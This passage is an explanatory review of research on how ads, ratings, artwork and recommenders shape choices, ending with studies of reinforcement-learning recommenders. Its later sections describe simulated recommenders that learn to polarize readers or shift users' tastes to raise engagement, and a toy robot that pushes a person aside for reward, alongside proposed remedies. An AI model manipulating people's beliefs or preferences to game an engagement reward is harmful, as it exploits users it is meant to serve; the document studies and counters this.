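Shapiro (1980) raised a different problem, which arises when there is more than one buyer. Dixit and Norman's calculation assumes that the people who had the product before the ad will value it most afterward. But an ad may bring the product to someone who values it more than the existing customers do, and their calculation leaves out that gain.

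The result also requires advertising to raise the price, and Bagwell describes the evidence for this as mixed. But competing companies may advertise too much even when prices fall, because an ad can be profitable simply by taking customers from a rival.

### Raising one person's demand at a time

The snack ad makes every pack worth $4 more, and ads in the classic models likewise raise demand across the whole market. A platform with data on each user can instead tailor ads to individuals. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) point out that tailoring can make ads more informative for some users while allowing greater manipulation of others.

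In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) work out how selective persuasion affects prices. In their main example, people's valuations of a product are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, say $100. A single seller charges everyone the same price. The cost of persuading a person rises with the square of the increase in their valuation, so doubling the increase costs four times as much.

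Without ads, the seller charges $50. If an ad has to raise everyone's valuation equally, the most profitable price is about $57. If the seller can choose whom to persuade and by how much, it is about $82. The average surplus per person, counting those who don't buy, follows from the same assumptions:

| Advertising | Price | Surplus by earlier valuations | Surplus by later valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
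| None | $50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| The same for everyone | $57 | $8.20 | $16.30 |
| Targeted for profit | $82 | −$18.90 | $1.60 |

A seller that raises its price from $50 to $82 would ordinarily lose many of its customers, but targeted ads let it keep them. The seller spends nothing on people who would pay $82 anyway or who would cost too much to persuade. It shows everyone else just enough advertising to raise what they are willing to pay to exactly $82, because persuading them further would waste money. Some people who originally valued the product at about $18 end up paying $82 for it.

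Advertising to everyone equally leaves consumers worse off judged by how they valued the product before the ads, but better off judged by how they value it afterward. Targeting ads for profit leaves them worse off by both measures. The persuaded buyers gain nothing even by their later valuations, because they pay the full amount they now think the product is worth. The enthusiasts, who needed no persuading, pay $32 more than before.

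Targeting could also lower the price. If ads raise many people's valuations to about $27, the seller can earn more by charging $27 and selling to all of them than by charging $50 to a few. People who already liked the product then pay much less. The persuaded buyers still lose by their original valuations, but consumers gain in total. A seller that controls its own advertising has no reason to choose this plan. A platform that wants buyers to come back might move partway toward it.

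In Dai and Koh's model, the seller also chooses how much people learn about whether the product suits them. The most profitable combination is "no information and all hype". The best combination for consumers, judged by their original valuations, is some information and no hype.

All of this assumes that someone can raise a particular person's valuation by a chosen amount. Advertisers can choose whom to reach, but the evidence that they can persuade people that precisely is much weaker.

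### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), which reports three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked pages that tend to appeal to extraverts or introverts, for example. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, showed women in both groups ads written for extraverts and ads written for introverts. Women who saw an ad that matched their group were about 50% more likely to buy something than those who saw a mismatched one. Across the campaigns, matching increased clicks by up to 40%.

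The ads in the beauty campaign used different pitches to sell the same retailer's products, so they did not work by matching each woman with a more suitable product, as Nelson's theory says ads do. The 50% increase was still very small in absolute terms, since the campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or roughly one for every 8,000 women.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) argued that the campaigns were not true experiments, because nobody had assigned the ads at random. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who within that audience sees each ad, favoring people who are likely to respond to it. The women who saw a matching ad may therefore have already differed from those who saw a mismatched one. If the software showed the extravert ad to the keenest shoppers among the extraverts, but not among the introverts, the matching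 ad would sell more even if matching ads to personality had no effect.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but without random assignment the data can't rule out that explanation, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

Later studies avoid this problem by assigning messages at random, and their results are mixed. Dai and Koh cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which personalized messages written by a language model had significantly more influence than non-personalized ones, including in marketing. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each of several thousand Americans and had it write messages on political issues tailored to them. The messages were persuasive, but on the whole no more so than untailored ones.

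Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested political ads in advance to learn which worked best on whom. In one study, choosing ads this way was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternative strategies they tried. Most of that advantage came from one of the two issues, though, and using more than one characteristic of the person added nothing detectable. In a second study the advantage was smaller. If this holds for consumer products, a rough division of the audience may capture most of the benefit, and a detailed psychological profile may add little. (Whether a chatbot gains more by adapting over a whole conversation is a separate question.)

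Studies that compare ads matched to people's personalities with mismatched ads are likely to overstate what matching adds. A company that gave up matching would show everyone its best general ad, not show extraverts the ads for introverts. Researchers also cannot tell from clicks and purchases whether an ad changed anyone's tastes.

### Products that look better than they are

A platform may not need a tailored message if it can tell which products a user will overrate. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) call such products "glossy" in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. Their examples include mobile games like Candy Crush and FarmVille, which attract players with sophisticated graphics, often let them succeed early, and then earn money from in-game purchases.

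In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Each product is either good or bad, and the user learns about its quality only from bad news she gets while using it. Bad products eventually produce bad news and good ones never do. If a bad product is glossy, the news can't arrive until the gloss has worn off. The longer she uses a product without bad news, the more confident she becomes that it is good. The platform always charges what she expects the product to be worth, so the price rises with her confidence.

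The user knows that some bad products look appealing, and she allows for this. But she doesn't realize that the platform has tracked how similar people use the same products and can tell which bad ones will look appealing to someone like her. She therefore infers nothing about a product from the platform's decision to offer it to her.

Suppose a user is considering two games, A and B. A good game is worth $10 a month to her and a bad one is worth nothing. As far as she can tell, each has a 50% chance of being good, so she will pay $5 a month for either. In this model, half of all bad games are glossy and no good ones are. The platform knows from its data that A is not glossy, which raises its chance of being good to two in three. It also knows that B is glossy and therefore worthless.

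If the gloss lasts forever, the platform earns more by offering B, because no bad news will ever arrive and the price can rise from $5 toward $6.67 as her confidence grows. With A, there is a one-in-three chance that bad news will eventually end the sales. So the platform sells her B, which it knows is bad, even though A would have been worth $6.67 to her on average at a starting price of $5.

If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform prefers A, because bad news about B is certain to come soon, while A may never produce any. She then gets the game that is more likely to be good, which she couldn't have picked out herself. The platform has the same data and the same motive whether the gloss wears off quickly or slowly. It profits from the data either way, but she benefits only when the gloss wears off quickly.

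A wider choice of products can leave the user worse off. In this example, each game has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two games and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when gloss lasts a long time and all the products look about equally promising to the user, adding products beyond a certain number lowers her welfare and raises the platform's profit.

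The harm in this model comes from the user's false beliefs. Her tastes never change, and she would refuse game B if she had the platform's information.

The result depends heavily on the user not drawing conclusions from what the platform offers her. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat an offer of anything other than the most promising-looking product as a sign of manipulation, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could then make no use of its data. They leave open whether people will learn to do this as they get used to such platforms. The model also assumes that she never directly observes how much good a product is doing her, which is more plausible for vitamins than for shoes.

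Suspicious users are not completely safe either. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, shoppers treat a product's prominence as a clue about whether it suits them. A platform can benefit from a non-binding norm against using personal data to order products, because shoppers who believe the platform follows the norm stop treating the order as a clue. This helps the platform keep its more profitable product on top.

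The conclusion of Brookings' *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* depends on how long a product's gloss, the surface appeal that hides its flaws, lasts. No one has measured this across the products on a real platform. The model treats short-lived gloss as equivalent to users quickly discovering and correcting their mistakes. People discover within a day that a kettle leaks, but a food supplement that does nothing may keep its gloss for years. A slot machine may too, because every win seems to confirm that the next one is close.

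## How position, ratings and packaging change choices

A recommender influences people even when no advertiser is involved. It has to put one item first, it often displays a predicted rating, and every item comes with a title and a picture. Researchers have changed these features without changing the items, then recorded what people chose or how they judged what they got.

### Predicted ratings as anchors

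Many sites show users a prediction of how much they will like something, usually in stars. A number that people have just seen can pull their own estimates toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) used three laboratory experiments to test whether predicted ratings have this effect. An earlier version of the paper, in Felfernig, Chen and Mandl's *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (2011), describes the experiments in detail.

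In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw a message giving the rating that a recommender supposedly expected from them. The number was invented, either 4.5 or 1.5. Some people saw it before the episode and some afterward, and some read that the system was "in its early stages of development". Each group had about 30 people, and these were their average ratings:

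| Rating in the message | Seen before the episode | Seen after the episode | Seen before, from an unproven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |

People who saw no message rated the episode 3.22 stars on average. Among those who saw the message first, seeing the high number rather than the low one raised ratings by an average of 0.70 stars. This difference is 0.71 standard deviations, by convention a medium-to-large effect.

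The message had about the same effect whether viewers saw it before or after the episode. Seeing it afterward could not change how much they had enjoyed watching, so it probably affected how they translated their experience into a star rating. The experiment therefore shows a change in judgment, although the paper's title mentions preferences. Nobody checked later whether the viewers who saw 4.5 were keener to watch another episode.

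When the message came from an unproven system, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. That is plausible, but the groups were small, so the shrinkage could be partly due to chance.

The second experiment used a real recommender. Each of 197 people watched a show they had not seen, for which the system predicted a rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The researchers showed each person the actual prediction, the prediction raised by 1.5 stars, the prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised number rated their show 0.40 stars above the actual prediction, and people who saw the lowered number rated theirs 0.12 stars below it, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Showing the actual prediction had no detectable effect on ratings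 compared with showing none.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes. Each person saw 40 jokes with predicted ratings, 30 of which were off by 0.5 to 1.5 stars in either direction. Participants' ratings shifted roughly linearly, by about 0.35 stars for each star of distortion. The effect varied a great deal from person to person, and a few people's ratings moved slightly away from the displayed number.

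### What people will pay for a song

People spend no money when they rate something, so they may not think hard about the rating. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018) instead asked people how much they would pay for digital songs they did not own. The first of three experiments displayed random star ratings, and the second displayed altered versions of real predictions. In the third, people had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

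In all three experiments, people would pay more for songs shown with more stars. Each extra star raised the price they would pay by 10% to 15%, according to the Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015). Based on the regressions in the online appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, an extra displayed star in the second and third experiments raised the price about a quarter as much as an extra star in the system's true prediction of how much someone would enjoy the song.

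The third experiment is the most informative because star ratings affected how much people were willing to pay even for songs they had just heard. Ratings can provide information about an unfamiliar song, so paying more for a highly rated one may be sensible, but people need that information much less after listening to the song.

The effect is large enough to create a sale. A listener who would pay at most $1.00 for a song might pay up to $1.10 if it displayed one more star, and would then buy it at $1.09. By her original valuation, she has overpaid by 9 cents. Here too, the rating changes her judgment, which can change her choice. The experiments don't show that listeners' preferences shifted, because they measured what a song seemed worth while the stars were on the screen.

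### When distorted ratings become training data

Recommenders learn from ratings, including those that their own predictions have influenced. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If she responds as people did to the jokes, she gives it 3.35. The company then measures an error of 0.65 stars instead of a full star, so the system looks more accurate than it is.

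Her 3.35 then goes into the training data. If the system displays 3.35 to the next user with the same tastes, he gives the film about 3.12, so in this simple case an accidental error fades. But if the company deliberately displays one star more than it predicts every time, the predictions settle about half a star too high, and the displayed ratings about one and a half stars too high.

Mistakes also persist because a film that the system underrates sinks down the list, so few people watch it and add ratings that could correct the error. Errors can also spread between users, because collaborative filtering looks for people with similar ratings. Two people may have given a film the same rating only because they saw different predictions. Carlson School of Management describes a "self-perpetuating cycle" in which recommendations shape ratings and ratings shape the next recommendations. The laboratory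 experiments support the first half of that cycle, but they did not run it for several rounds, so they can't show how far a real platform would drift.

### Being shown and being well matched

A prominent place on the screen can change what people choose, even without a rating. The effect is hard to measure because platforms show things to the people most likely to want them. If viewers often watch the films Netflix recommends, the recommendations may have influenced them, or Netflix may have predicted what they would have watched anyway.

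Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study first posted in November 2025, separated the two with a statistical model of viewing at Netflix. In the model, a title's appeal to a viewer on a given day is

appeal = match with her tastes + bonus for its place on the home page + chance

The model infers a viewer's tastes from what she has watched before. The bonus for placement depends on whether a title fills the banner at the top, is among the 25 most prominent titles or is among the top 100. The researchers estimated the model from 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. They could separate taste from placement because Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to its recommendations, so similar viewers see different titles.

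They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made one category of titles more prominent, such as films or programs in a particular language, by giving it places that other titles would have had. The researchers measured how much of the viewing lost by less prominent titles moved to each other title, and how much disappeared because people watched nothing. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. This is good evidence for the model, but the figures that follow come from the model rather than the experiment.

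Zielnicki and colleagues compared two probabilities: that a viewer watches a title when Netflix has chosen to recommend it to her, and that an average viewer watches it without a recommendation. They split the difference into three parts. An invented title that roughly matches their results shows how the split works. The table gives the number of viewers, out of 1,000, who watch it on a given day:

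| | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewers | 1 | 3 |
| Viewers Netflix would choose | 16 | 30 |

The number of viewers rises from 1 to 30, a difference of 29. Fifteen of these come from selection, because the viewers Netflix chooses are more likely to watch the title even without a recommendation. Two come from exposure, the effect of recommending the title to average viewers. The other 12 come from targeting, because a recommendation adds 14 viewers in the well-matched group, 12 more than it adds among average viewers. In the study, selection accounted for 51.3% of the difference, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%.

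Exposure accounts for a small share because an average viewer's chance of watching is tiny to begin with, so even roughly tripling it adds few views. A studio that paid to show this title to random viewers would gain 2 views per 1,000, compared with 14 if it reached the viewers Netflix would have chosen.

The split between exposure and targeting assumes that a given place on the page adds the same amount to a title's appeal for every viewer. In the model, well-matched viewers respond more only because the added appeal makes more difference to someone who was already close to watching. The model does not account for the possibility that some people are especially inclined to follow recommendations whatever their tastes.

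Zielnicki and colleagues also simulated replacing Netflix's recommender. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, a list of the most popular titles by 12%, and the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier by 4%. Most viewing would therefore continue even with random recommendations, partly because people can search for what they want.

These figures all measure changes in what people chose, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to draw precise conclusions about users' welfare. Five of the six worked for Netflix, and the sixth had been a paid contractor there. Prominence can also affect how people choose. In the earlier film-rental experiment, it made customers slightly less sensitive to price.

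### Changing what people expect

A recommendation may work by reminding someone that a film exists or by persuading her that she will like it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate these effects on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site was most likely to recommend into three groups. For six months, the site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers asked users what they expected of films in the second group, which drew attention to those films without recommending them. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor asked about.

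Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those the site only asked about and 3.0% of those it could recommend. This suggests that recommendations do much more than remind people of films. The comparison may overstate this extra effect, though, because a survey question is probably a weaker reminder than a place on the home page.

When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also changed their beliefs: it made them more certain and moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. Some of this change came from what they read on the film's details page, which the recommendation made them more likely to open.

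Whether that helps her depends on whose forecast is better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, analyzed 551 cases in which MovieLens members guessed how they would rate an unseen film and rated it at least a day later. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions. Better recommenders trained on the same site's data reached 0.54 to 0.59. A guess might influence the rating that follows it, but guesses also had a correlation of 0.67 with ratings that members had given years earlier to films they later reported as unseen.

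A user who replaces her own expectation with the site's may therefore end up with a less accurate forecast. The risk is smaller than these averages suggest, because recommendations mainly moved people who were unsure, and unsure people's guesses are less accurate.

Aridor and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that watching a film changed what users expected of similar films. A recommendation alone had no such effect. A recommender that gets someone to watch one film may therefore influence later choices that it doesn't steer directly. This is closer to a lasting effect than anything in the anchoring experiments, but it is a change in users' beliefs about the films and doesn't show that their tastes have changed.

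### The company an item keeps

The other items in a list can also change what people choose. In a study in the proceedings edited by Felfernig and colleagues, Teppan and Felfernig asked people how they would invest €5,000. One group chose among bonds, gold and mixed funds, in increasing order of risk and return. Another group had the same options plus shares, which had a higher risk and return than the funds. Significantly more people in the second group chose the funds, which were the most extreme option in the first list but a compromise in the second.

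Adding a savings account as the safest option similarly seemed to make people more likely to choose bonds, but that result could easily be chance. The money was imaginary, and the study shows only that people's choices changed. Still, it suggests that a recommender could sell more of a product by selecting what appears beside it, without changing the product's description.

### Titles, thumbnails and artwork

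Before people click on a video, most of what they know about it comes from its title and its thumbnail, the small picture that represents it. Both advertise the video, even if nobody has paid for them. A title like "How to descale a kettle" describes what the video offers, while "You're ruining your kettle" worries viewers, who have to click to find out whether it's true.

A company can mislead users without intending to. If it tests many titles and keeps the one with the most clicks, it will end up with exaggerated titles whenever exaggeration attracts clicks. Suppose 5% of users click on a plain title and 80% of them are glad they did, while 9% click on an alarming one and 30% of them are glad. The company would keep the alarming title, even though only 2.7% of all users click on it and are glad they did, compared with 4% for the plain title.

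In *The Power of a Picture*, Netflix says its 2014 research found that artwork was the biggest influence on members' decisions to watch something, and that they spent an average of 1.8 seconds considering each title. In its artwork tests, faces with complex emotions did better than stoic ones, and villains did surprisingly well. Netflix defined the "winning" image as the one that produced the most engagement, which may not be the one that best represents the film.

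Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*, measured the effect of thumbnails on a major short-video platform. Many creators upload videos without choosing a thumbnail, and the platform used to default to a frame from the middle of the video. The new system, built at Google, selects several frames from each video and tries them on viewers. It records whether each viewer watches or skips, and gradually shows the more successful frames more often while still occasionally trying the others.

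The researchers randomly assigned users to the new system or the old default. The new thumbnails increased "satisfied" clicks by 1.72% and "satisfied" engagement by 3.23%. Both measures take into account longer viewing and responses such as likes and saves. Showing the candidate frames at random did worse than the default, so the gain came from learning which pictures viewers responded to. The system chooses the picture only after the platform has ranked the videos, which helps separate the effect of the picture from that of position.

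The new thumbnails changed what viewers chose, and probably what they believed the video contained. The satisfaction measures make it unlikely that the thumbnails were mostly bait, since disappointed viewers tend to leave early. But the results do not show whether the winning frames were clearer about the videos or merely more alluring. They also do not show whether viewers would have preferred what they would otherwise have watched, or whether their tastes changed.

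A platform can also show different pictures of the same thing to different people. If a film has both a love story and gunfights, the platform might show the couple to someone who watches romances and the guns to someone who watches thrillers. In *Netflix Artwork Personalization via LLM Post-training*, Nam, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pick the artwork most likely to appeal to each Netflix user. Each title had between four and more than forty images to choose from. In tests on past data, the best versions scored 3% to 5% higher than the system Netflix was using.

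Each picture can be accurate and still mislead. If the love story takes up ten minutes of a two-hour film, the picture of the couple gives the romance fan a false idea of the film. The models learned from which artwork users had engaged with before, so a higher score means a better guess about what will appeal to her, not a picture that represents the film better.

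## Why a recommender trained for engagement may change its users

Netflix's artwork system learns which picture appeals to a user now. A recommender can also learn from what she does days or weeks later, and it may then get more engagement by changing her tastes than by recommending what she already likes.

The usual method for learning from later results is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. In a recommender, the actions are recommendations and the reward is typically engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) report in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use the method.

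### An incentive nobody designed

Suppose a recommender can treat a user in one of two ways. Items that suit her present tastes earn 5 units of engagement a day. Sensational items earn only 2 on each of the first two days, because she doesn't much like them, but by the third day her tastes have moved and they earn 8 a day. Over H days, the totals are

present tastes: 5H

sensational items: 4 + 8(H − 2)

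| Days counted | Present tastes | Sensational items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 28 |
| 30 | 150 | 228 |

A recommender that plans more than four days ahead gets more engagement by changing the user's tastes, so training it only for engagement can lead it to change them even though nobody designed it to.

Many reinforcement learning systems have no fixed last day. They multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every day of delay, so a reward two days away counts γ² times as much as one today. With these numbers, changing the user yields more total reward when 2 + 6γ² is greater than 5, or when γ is above about 0.71. Researchers commonly set γ much higher than that when they want a system to plan ahead.

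The gain can also persist when many users leave. If a third of the people who saw the sensational items quit after the second day, average engagement per person over 30 days would still be slightly higher than with items that suited them all along.

The calculation assumes that tastes change this way and that the system has shown people enough sensational items to detect the change. It also doesn't show that the change is bad, since the same numbers could describe a listener who needs two evenings to start enjoying jazz. A system that looked only one day ahead would never play it to her. The engagement totals are the same in both cases, so a system trained only to maximize engagement would not favor the jazz over the sensational items.

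### Learning to polarize simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender influences a user's opinions to increase later engagement. They use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so their results do not distinguish changes in belief from changes in preference.

One test for tampering compares two recommenders that learn in the same way, one in the ordinary world and the other in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what people like. If the first ever recommends something that the second would not, the first is exploiting its influence over the user. The test doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a recommender that introduces a listener to jazz also counts as tampering.

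Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether it would learn to tamper. It shows each reader 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They assumed, based on research about social media, that articles from the opposing side make readers more partisan, so a right-wing article makes this reader more likely to click on left-wing ones later. The system's only information about readers is which articles they click on.

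The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it mostly showed left-wing readers centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of readers they were. For the next quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. For right-wing readers, it used the same strategy with left and right swapped. It did not try to polarize the centrist, whose tastes it could not usefully change. It used the same three phases on partisan readers who were not in its training data.

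A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing reader seven right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If those seven articles raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 75%, the maximum the simulation allows, she clicks on about 11 of the last 15 articles instead of 6.

The simulation had the polarizing effect built in, so it shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect, but it doesn't test whether real readers respond this way. The polarizing strategy also earned only slightly higher rewards than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept converging on the polarizing strategy even though others did about as well.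 But the small advantage also suggests that a company in this position could give up the strategy without losing much, if it knew that its recommender was using it.

### Planning less far ahead

An obvious remedy is to shorten the planning horizon. A recommender that counts only today's engagement compares 5 with 2 and never starts recommending the sensational items. But it would also never play the jazz, and shortening the horizon is less reliable than it sounds.

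Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that change the people or data they learn from. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the system behaves as if it did not. One way to hide an incentive is to make the system short-sighted, so that it learns only from its current reward. They tested how well this works with a simple game in which the software can give up half a point in each round to gain a full point in the next. Short-sighted software should never make that sacrifice.

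Simple short-sighted learners behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy was still short-sighted, but the copies now often made the sacrifice, especially when there were many of them. Those that happened to sacrifice did better over several rounds, so the training duplicated them.

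Companies may do something similar by hand. If a company runs ten versions of a short-sighted recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it selects for effects that take a month to appear, including any effect on users' tastes.

Some short-sighted learners failed without any copying. In three of five runs, a common method called Q-learning kept making the sacrifice 80% to 90% of the time, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. It seldom changed its behavior, so most of its sacrifices coincided with the payoff from a sacrifice made just before, and the software credited that payoff to the current move. A short-sighted recommender could make the same mistake with sensational items. If it happens to have shown them for weeks, its records will contain many clicks on them and no sign that users once preferred something else.

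Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Its users grow more interested in any topic they see at the top of the page, and they return more often if they like what they find. Adding population-based training made the system more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and a single type of user typically came to dominate. Such a change in the mix can shift measured tastes even if no one changes their mind. For example, the average reader becomes more extreme if moderate readers leave a site and extreme ones stay.

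As a safeguard, the researchers rotated the systems among separate groups of users, so that a system that changed one group would move to another before it could benefit. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Leaving changed tastes out of the score

Another approach lets the system plan ahead but gives it no credit for engagement that comes from changing the user. A recommendation can lead to later clicks directly, because the user likes the item, or indirectly, because the item changes her tastes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose an objective that counts only the effects that do not come from changing her tastes.

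The system does this by scoring each plan as if her tastes had developed in some default way, whatever it recommends. If the default in the earlier example is that her tastes stay the same, the sensational items score 2 every day, however long she watches them, for a total of 2H. Items that suit her present tastes total 5H, so recommending them scores higher over any number of days.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a robot that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, or 1 point if it takes a long path and the ice cream melts on the way. A person is blocking the short path. A robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the person into a river. A robot with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person were still standing there, so pushing earns it no extra points and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it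 takes the short path.

A recommender of this kind would have no incentive to change users' tastes, but it would still serve tastes that had changed by accident. If a user started watching gambling streams because the recommender had shown her a few, it would keep recommending them.

Unintended changes to users' tastes can be common. When Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, users' tastes still drifted, but less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. The method protects people only if their tastes are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may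 be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides, but they say that stability is hard to prove. In their example, the content that a user finds most interesting, given her current views, would also radicalize her, so a recommender could radicalize her just by showing her what interests her most.

The designers also have to say how her tastes would have developed by default. Experiments cannot measure this beyond effects one step ahead, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without the influence, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. The simplest default is to freeze an estimate of her tastes and score everything against it. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the estimate goes out of date. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, the system will keep showing her very little of it. Updating the estimate fixes this, but the new estimate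 then includes any changes the recommender has made to her tastes.

### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and three colleagues, proposes that before releasing a recommender, companies predict how it would change its users and penalize changes they have no reason to trust.

The method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, or vector, u_t, and each item as another vector, x. The value of an item to her is the product of the two:

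value = u_t · x

In the paper's simulation, both vectors are directions on a circle. An item that points the same way as her preferences is worth 1, an item 60 degrees away is worth 0.5, and one that points the opposite way is worth −1. When her preferences turn, the same item becomes worth more or less to her.

A platform can observe only the lists of items it offered and what people chose from them, not these vectors. Carroll and colleagues assume a formula that links preferences to choices, in which people are more likely to choose items that match their preferences. They then train a neural network on past choices to infer the preferences that would make those choices likely. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they let it offer a list, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to her history and repeat. They run this simulation many times to forecast how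 her preferences would change.

The forecast depends on the assumed formula, though in the tests a moderately wrong formula made the results only slightly worse. It also depends on the records. If the new recommender would change users in ways that no earlier one did, the network has little relevant data to learn from.

Deciding which predicted changes are bad is harder, and the paper avoids defining them. Instead, it names a few "safe shifts", which are probably harmless ways for preferences to develop, and treats large departures from them as suspect. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" change that would occur if a recommender showed her items at random.

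The penalized system maximizes the sum of three scores, which rate the items each user chooses by her current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed naturally. The first score is ordinary engagement. The other two fall when the system leads her to choose things she would not otherwise have valued.

The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their preferences are represented as directions on a circle, and all start out pointing roughly the same way. Users choose more consistently in two regions of the circle, which makes them easier to satisfy there, and they are especially consistent in one of the two. With random recommendations, most users drifted toward the region where choices are less consistent. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove them to the other region, where engagement was highest.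 A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Short-sighted, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
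| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The system trained with unpenalized reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. It did worst on the other three rows of the table, yet a company that looked only at the top row would have picked it.

The penalty reversed the order. Penalized reinforcement learning scored 16.05 on the combined measure, and its engagement fell to 5.28, about 8% below the short-sighted system's. But the researchers trained it to maximize that same measure, so its high score shows that the training worked, not that the measure captures what is good for users. The equal weights are also a choice, but the penalized version still beats unpenalized reinforcement learning as long as each of the two added scores counts at least a fifth as much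 as engagement.

The researchers got those results knowing exactly how the simulated users' preferences worked, an advantage no company has. When they instead used the neural network to both train and evaluate the systems, penalized reinforcement learning still scored higher, with a predicted combined score of 15.15 against 7.17 for the unpenalized version. The true scores were 15.52 and 3.36, so the network ranked the two correctly but predicted more than twice the unpenalized version's true score.

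### Is random exposure natural?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user's preferences with those she would develop if she could see everything on the platform and choose freely, but nobody can observe a user in that situation. Random recommendations are a substitute because they at least remove the recommender's own selection, and a company could try them on some users.

The preferences a user would develop under random recommendations are an odd standard for what is natural. A random selection reflects the catalogue, so if half of a site's videos are gambling streams, about half of what the user sees will be too, and her "natural" preferences will include whatever effect that has on her. Earlier recommenders also shaped the catalogue, because creators make what those recommenders rewarded. Without a recommender, people ask friends, follow critics and return to what they liked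 before, rather than choosing at random.

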